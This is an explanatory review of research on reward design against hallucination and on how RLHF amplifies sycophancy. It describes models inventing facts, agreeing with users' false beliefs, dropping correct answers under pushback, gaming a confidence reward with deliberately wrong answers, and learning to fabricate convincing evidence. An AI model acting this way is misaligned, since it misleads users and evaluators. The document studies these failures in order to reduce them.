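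The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average, so the model doesn't need to calculate its confidence during training. Suppose that two of ten answers are right, six are wrong and two are abstentions. Under the three-way reward the average is −0.4, so the abstentions are better than average and become more probable. If six are right and two are wrong instead, the average is +0.4 and abstention becomes less probable. Under the binary reward, abstentions and errors always score the same, so any correct answer in the group makes both less probable. In the experiment, abstention soon fell to nearly zero with this reward.

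Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. In one condition the model also received retrieved documents, which could be incomplete or misleading. The table gives averages over the four sets. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
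|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With documents* | | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 87% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 34% |
| *From memory* | | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

When the model had documents to read, training with the three-way reward produced 28.9 percentage points fewer errors than training with the binary one, but also 7.8 points fewer correct answers, or nearly four errors avoided for each correct answer lost. It still gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model before training. When the model answered from memory, the number of correct answers hardly changed, so the whole reduction in errors came from answering fewer questions. Training can improve how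 well a model reads documents, but when a fact is missing from both the model and the documents, the model can only guess or leave it out.

Under the three-way reward, the rate in the last column fell to about a third, so the tendency to fabricate was much weaker but still present. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model still gave a wrong answer 15.5% of the time.

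Caution learned on CRAG carried over to the other question sets. With documents, the error rate on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one source, was 14.9% under the three-way reward and 37.0% under the binary one. On MuSiQue, whose questions need even more steps, the three-way reward lowered the error rate from 73.7% to 15.9% relative to the binary one, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 26.1% to 15.0%. It did not reduce accuracy on school arithmetic, where the model answered 84.6% of problems correctly, compared with 83.0% before training, and abstained on 2.7%. A model trained on the same questions by SFT with "I don't know" labels was much less selective, abstaining on 91% of the arithmetic problems and solving 2%.

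Larger models had less room to improve. With documents, Llama 3.3 70B's error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its rate of correct answers stayed at about 51%. It already abstained on about a fifth of the questions before training.

A developer can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. If the reward for "I don't know" is a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above (1 + a)/2, which is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = +0.5. On CRAG with documents, raising a from 0 to +0.5 reduced errors from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct answers fell by more, from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering a from 0 to −0.5 raised errors to 26.9% and increased correct answers by only about one percentage point.

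These rewards depend on recognising correct answers. In the main experiment, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer, and two other judging models gave similar final scores. When the researchers trained with a simple rule-based checker instead, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The checker probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If a checker accepts fewer than half of a model's answers overall, and the model cannot predict which ones will pass, its best policy is to say "I don't know" every time.

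Scoring the model's current answers also seems to matter. DPO on a fixed set of pairs left the error rate at 51.1%, close to where it started. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Saying "I don't know" throws away whatever partial knowledge a model has. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state a confidence q with every answer and uses the reward

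R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest, at p², when q equals p. A model that is right 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.04 with a stated confidence of 20%, and −0.6 with 100%. If it is right 70% of the time, it averages 0.49 with a stated confidence of 70% and 0.40 with 100%. Since p² increases with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

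*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by taking a reward that depends on a stated risk threshold, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. One trained model can then serve users who require different levels of confidence, because software can hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a user's required level.

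A logarithmic penalty also gives a model the best expected reward for stating its true confidence in any given answer, but the penalty has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, explains that a model could exploit this by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence near zero. If the model is 20% confident in its best guess, giving that guess honestly has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The Brier version removes this incentive because the honest guess has an expected reward of 0.04. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do learn to exploit such flaws on practical datasets, which earlier experiments had not clearly shown.

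*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method in which the model states its confidence in each answer. High confidence earns a large reward if the answer is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. The method requires knowing only whether each answer was correct, not how confident the model should have been. One of the newest variants, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

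These rewards change how the model presents false answers more than how often it gives them. An invented birthday marked "20% confident" is less misleading than one stated as fact, but only if the user sees the number or the software acts on it.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that all have answers, so "I don't know" is never rewarded. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on how often models abstain. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on questions with no answer, such as a word problem with a necessary number missing. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know.

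All four models became less willing to decline unanswerable word problems after the training, and most ended up answering nearly all of them. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, declined 30% before the training and 8% after it. One problem had been edited to remove the fact that a set of consecutive numbers starts with 1, which made it impossible to work out which number had been erased. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

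The remedy replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, where only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, and a manual check found that about 87% of a sample were unanswerable. Each cell below compares ordinary training with training on this mix.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics, declined | Unanswerable factual questions, declined | School arithmetic, correct | AMC 2023 competition, correct |
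|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

A small change in the data restored abstention in the three larger models and extended it to factual questions, but lowered their scores by 2 to 5 points in school arithmetic and 3 to 8 points on competition problems. The smallest model learned to decline mathematics problems only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

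The factual result does not show that the models can tell a birthday they know from one they don't. The test consisted entirely of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues did not also test ordinary factual questions.

The reward does not directly train the model to make this distinction either. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer and an unjustified "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing carries no penalty. Abstaining is worthwhile only when the model suspects that the problem has no solution. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, declining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9p, where p is its chance of solving a solvable problem. Answering is better whenever p is above 11%, so a model with a 20% chance should still guess. If half of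 the problems were unanswerable, declining would earn at least as much as answering, even for a model that could solve every solvable problem. This may help explain why larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on solvable ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy was about 55% when the training set had no unanswerable problems and 45% when they made up half of it.

### Accuracy and coverage in long answers

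Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two reasoning models on trivia, questions that need long answers, and mathematics problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable. For short answers, a correct reply earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and an error 0, so guessing earned more on average than refusing only if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right.

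After Qwen3 4B was trained on TriviaQA's training questions, its correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, another set of trivia questions, which it had not been trained on, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so the improvement came entirely from declining to answer. The other model, MiMo 7B, became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its errors on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose mainly after the errors had levelled off.

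For long answers, the reward was 1 if every claim in the answer was supported and 0 otherwise. This strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims is fully supported 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers with little information. In this example, the short answer would still score higher after the full deduction, earning 0.39 on average against 0.12 for the long one.

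The answers did become shorter. These figures for Qwen3 4B multiply the average number of claims per answer by the share that were true or false:

| Qwen3 4B, before → after training | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (general factual questions) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

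Training removed most of the false claims from the biographies without reducing their average coverage, even though the model now declined about 30% of the requests. On the other two tests, where most claims were already true, the model omitted about three true claims for each false one it avoided. A reader who wants a full account of a well-documented subject could reasonably prefer the original model.

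Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, judged the biographies and the LongFact answers, while GPT-OSS-120B supplied the training rewards. These two improvements are therefore unlikely to come only from learning what GPT-OSS-120B tends to reward. But each test had only 100 questions, and the size of the gain depended on the set-up. The figures above come from a version in which the model also summarised its reasoning for the judge. When the judge saw only the final answer, 52% of the claims in Qwen3 4B's biographies were true instead of 76%. MiMo 7B improved much less. Even with the summary, the share of true claims in its biographies rose only from 19% to 27%.

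## A mathematical account of how approval training increases agreement

Ordinary RLHF rewards the answers people prefer, without checking the facts, and people may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on such a reward makes a model more sycophantic, and by how much.

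In this account, A(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an answer y endorses the stance in a prompt x. A user may state the stance openly ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or imply it through a loaded question. A model's sycophancy is its average A over prompts in which the stance is false, so agreeing with a true belief doesn't count. The average includes cases where the model would have made the same mistake unprompted, so it doesn't separate deference from ignorance.

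### From reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues start from the optimal solution to the usual RLHF objective. Let s be the strength of the optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. A larger s lets the trained model, π_s, move further from the starting model, π_ref. The solution is then

π_s(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(s·r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training at this optimum only reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

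Theorem 1 follows almost at once. For any bounded behaviour g, such as agreeing with a false belief,

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers to the prompt. Since Z is always positive, the behaviour grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^(s·r), meaning that answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. To prove this, let w be the weight and E an average over the starting model's answers. The average of g after training is E[g·w]/E[w]. Subtracting E[g] leaves (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w])/E[w], and the numerator is the covariance of g and w.

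Suppose the reward is 1 for agreeing with the user's false belief and 0 for correcting it, and the strength is 1. Each agreeing answer then has a weight of e, about 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the trained model agrees with probability 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or about 54%. These are the results for other starting points and for a much greater strength:

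| Agreement before training | After, strength 1 | After, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

At strength 1, agreement rises by 24 points from a start of 30%, but by only 3 points from 2% and 6 points from 90%. Sycophancy grows most when the starting model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is almost immune if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. The last column shows that this holds only for moderate optimisation. A model is safe at every strength only if it never agrees to begin with. A model may also answer a question correctly but sometimes give in when a user disputes the answer, so knowledge alone does not prevent sycophancy.

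Real rewards vary within each group, so the effect of training depends on how the average weight of agreeing answers compares with that of corrections. Under weak optimisation, the group with the higher average reward gains share (Theorem 2). Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine tenths of corrections earn 0 and the best tenth earn 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at strength 0.5 its share rises from 30% to 34%. At strength 2 its share falls to 7%, because the best corrections now carry most of the weight. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high rewards. A developer therefore cannot safely predict the effect of a long training run from a short one.

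Best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, behaves similarly. Theorem 3 replaces the exponential weight with a power of the answer's rank among the starting model's answers. If every agreeing answer scores above every correction and the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the best of four answers agrees whenever at least one of the four does, which happens 76% of the time.

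### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement, but the preference has to enter the reward first. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the comparisons that train the reward model. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing answer and one correction, can raise one group's reward relative to the other's. For these pairs they define a bias statistic,

B(x) = the average of log(p / (1 − p)),

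where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, B(x) equals the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections (Theorem 4).

If raters choose the agreeing answer in 73% of mixed pairs, B is 1, which is the reward gap in the worked example. If they choose it in 55%, the gap is 0.2. A gap of 0.2 raises a model's agreement from 30% to 34% at strength 1 and to 54% at strength 5, so prolonged optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in behaviour.

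Even if raters choose agreement most of the time, the average reward may not favour it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be absurd or dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet B is about −0.09, and the average reward slightly favours correction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices imperfectly, Theorem 5 guarantees a reward for agreement only when B exceeds a margin that grows with the size of the misfit. With preference probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, equivalent to roughly a 56% preference for agreement.

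This bias favours whichever stance the user expresses, so B can be positive both for users who hold a view and for users who reject it. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a controversy would not remove the bias.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference that varied between datasets. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might have this bias: they may like a supportive tone even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and mark the correction as wrong. The second cause should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture,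 but did not test, that separating these two jobs would produce less sycophantic models.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenges the model's earlier answer by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, which had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

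The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so RLHF could make a model more truthful on average while making it more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

The exact share is uncertain. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the reward for agreement may be for an encouraging tone. At least one prompt contains no false belief, since it asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

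The share was similar for all three reward models, and Shapira and colleagues infer that a larger public reward model does not by itself solve the problem. Newer results in *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggest that size does help. The paper reports how often reward models that had judged a question correctly switched to a user's wrong answer. On MMLU questions, the rate was 55% for DeBERTa, a small model, and between 22% and 50% for four others. In the Skywork-Qwen family, the 8-billion-parameter model switched less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on all four question sets.

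Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-N selection to an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher reward, and less often on the others. The prediction held even though a different model had written the answers used to divide the prompts. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers, so this tests consistency more than it tests what happens in training. An existing RLHF version of the same Llama model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but that difference could have other causes.

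### The smallest correction

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), for prompts with a false stance.

Theorem 6 gives the value of λ that prevents any increase in agreement. This value is (1/s) · log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero. In the worked example, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1. Both kinds of answer then have a reward of 0, and the model still agrees 30% of the time.

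Other methods would also hold agreement at 30%, including not training at all. Of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty yields the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. It lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the relative probabilities among agreeing answers, and among the others, stay as RLHF set them. If RLHF has made a clear correction three times as likely as a muddled one, it stays three times as likely. But the penalty only prevents an increase and doesn't reduce the original 30%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training, so the penalty would leave most of it untouched.

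Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not suit new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts with a false stance. The single λ keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions require the developer to know which users are mistaken and to have a reliable detector of agreement. During training, the model may learn to endorse the false belief in ways the detector misses, perhaps by hinting at it.

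Shapira and colleagues proved these results without training a model on the corrected reward. An earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, supports the general idea. They trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and selected the highest-scoring of N responses. As N rose to 32, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward and less closely under the corrected one. They did not use the corrected reward in full training, and the poem experiment did not test factual errors.

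### Sycophancy without visible agreement

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt, a reward model that can represent any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and apply what they learn from one prompt to others, and training can stop short of the optimum or exploit flaws in the reward.

A model can become more sycophantic even when its training data doesn't favor agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied Shapira and colleagues' measure A to the pairs used for OLMo 3's DPO stage. About 6% of the preferred answers agreed with a stance in the prompt, as did about 6% of the rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 11% of the time.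 Under the rater-bias account, training on these pairs should have reduced sycophancy, but the model's tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure more than doubled.

Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller and far less sycophantic Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. DPO appears to have taught OLMo 3 the differences between the two models, including the difference in sycophancy, even though the answers themselves hardly showed it. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, sycophancy almost disappeared.

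A penalty on agreeing answers has little effect with such data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies during full DPO training of OLMo 3 7B. Penalising individual answers for sycophancy worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also loses some of DPO's benefits. A more successful method found a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy and penalised the model for relying on that direction when it favoured one answer over another. This stopped the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all of DPO's gains, although some other ways of measuring the reliance failed. The experiment suggests that the penalty in Theorem 6 would miss some of the sycophancy that arises in practice, but it does not refute the theorem, which concerns a reward that openly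 favours agreement.

### Applying the theorem to invented details

Theorem 1 holds for any bounded behaviour, so g can also represent whether a response contains an invented detail. Shapira and colleagues do not apply the theorem this way, and the figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose a starting model that does not know a person's birthday invents a date 40% of the time and admits ignorance 60% of the time. If raters cannot check the date and prefer the specific answer in 73% of comparisons, the reward gap is 1, and training at strength 1 raises fabrication to 64%. If they check every date and prefer the admission in 73% of comparisons, fabrication falls to 20%. If they check half the dates, the two preferences cancel out and fabrication stays at 40%. The same training method can therefore increase fabrication on obscure subjects and reduce it on subjects raters can easily look up.

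Rewarding specific answers would also increase the number of correct details when the model knows some of them. Lin and colleagues found that both true and false claims increased after ordinary preference training, although a language model, not a person, judged those answers.

Under this account, even a reward that consistently favours honesty makes fabrication rarer but does not eliminate it, because reweighting never reduces a possible answer's probability to zero. If admitting ignorance earns one point more than inventing a birthday, the strength must be about 4.2 to reduce the invented birthdays from 40% to 1%.

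## What human raters reward, and how sycophancy follows

According to Shapira and colleagues, preference training makes a model agree with more false beliefs only if raters tend to reward such agreement. Since 2023, researchers studying the ratings have found that raters prefer true answers but give truth little weight and miss many errors. In newer studies, researchers compare models at each stage of training, and some have found sycophancy well before preference training begins.

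### What raters choose

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) report in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters penalise refusals more than false statements. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

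A model that lacks a fact therefore risks a small penalty for inventing one and a large penalty for declining to answer. However, a model could have fulfilled nearly all of these requests, and raters may be more lenient when it declines to guess an obscure person's birthday.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Given only these labels, a statistical model predicted 71.3% of the human choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, and no single feature changed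 that chance by more than about six percentage points.

A test of more extreme cases used 266 misconceptions that a user states as fact. The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant from 2023, scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary training would rarely produce such persuasive falsehoods. The 95% figure may also partly reflect a preference for answers that give reasons.

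In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it.

| Compared with the other answer, the preferred one was | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
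|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The more agreeable answer won about 59% of non-tied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless because many users are right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher than its loss rate in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

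The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters preferred agreement by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF, but preferred disagreement by 2 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was strongest where raters had written the prompts. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that having different people write the prompts and rate the responses would reduce sycophancy, although the datasets also differ in many other ways.

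The newer analysis weakens the explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. Even a slight preference for flattery can still matter, since prolonged optimisation amplifies it. A reward model trained mainly on examples where the user is right may also learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they could not test either possibility.

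### Errors that raters miss

A confident tone makes false statements harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write confidently or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in confident texts. They marked more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Confident texts also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not prove that tone caused the higher scores, but a reward model trained on them could learn to favour confidence whether or not the content is true.

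*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

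| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed. The models fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the fabricated evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards, it included plausible quotations and statistics, and the arguments were less often self-contradictory.

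Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the reading task behind this well-known result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and changed the prompt, but those changes alone left accuracy close to chance. They reran only the setting with general preferences and did not repeat the human study.

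The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general. They do not dispute the wider risk, which has appeared in deployed systems trained on user feedback, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The flawed set-up does resemble a situation in which raters cannot check an invented birthday. In similar conditions, Wen and colleagues' models became better at making invented claims look like evidence.

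In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether an answer's explanation helps a rater decide if the answer is right. Language models supplied most of the ratings. The measure divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average of the rater's accuracy in each group after seeing the explanation. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model is.

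For Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, post-training raised accuracy on school arithmetic by as much as 56 points but hardly changed this measure. The most worrying change came at the DPO stage. Of Tülu's wrong arithmetic answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, raters rejected 71.7% after seeing the SFT checkpoint's explanation, but only 60.2% after seeing the DPO checkpoint's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made faulty explanations more fluent. Another possible reason is that a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where mistakes are harder to spot.

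In the small human part of the study, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. On factual questions, the language-model raters did not reliably benefit from a clearer writing style. Adding expressions of doubt only to the model's least confident answers worked no better than adding them to every answer. The measure improved by 3 to 9 points when a stronger model marked the false claims in each explanation, apparently because raters needed new information about what was true.

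### When sycophancy appears in training

Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during it. Open checkpoints now allow a closer look, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao and colleagues, covers 13 of them from five lineages.

Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. That number depends both on how strongly the user's claim pulls the model and on how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. Yao and colleagues separate the two by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question:

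gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a user's claim has a push of 1.5. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20% has a gap of 1.1, so it switches. A model that gives them 90% and 2% has a gap of 3.8, so it keeps its answer.

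Post-training typically made the lead of a model's first-choice answer over its second choice two to twenty times larger. Because of this larger lead, post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models when a question included a line such as "I think the answer is B". But the line still pushed them toward the suggested answer at least as strongly as it pushed base models.

Every base model also gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Yao and colleagues compared how base models and the finished models built from them ranked pairs of suggestions, and the rankings agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining. Some of this apparent deference is just a response to seeing an option mentioned. On one test, merely mentioning an option shifted answers toward it at least half as much as a professor's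 endorsement did.

Objections have a different effect when they come after the model has answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The training stage responsible varied by model. Tülu 3 dropped correct answers most often after SFT and improved with DPO, while OLMo 2 got worse at every stage.

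If the user instead replied with a specific wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it for 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo 2 changed even its firmest answers every time. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the models answered without reasoning. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about objections, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Its test presents a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it, and the user then disagrees. They measure how much more often the model changes the verdict after the objection than after a neutral remark.

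In most lineages, models were already sycophantic before post-training. For OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. For Apertus v1 8B, another open model, the rate stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and finished models, the rate typically changed by about 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others.

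The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Huang and Cai's questions always have two possible verdicts, so any objection points to the other one. Yao and colleagues' base models also gave in more often on a set of two-option questions. It may also be harder for a model to defend an inserted verdict than one it chose itself. Some developers now include instruction-style data in pretraining, so a base model may already have learned how assistants respond to objections.

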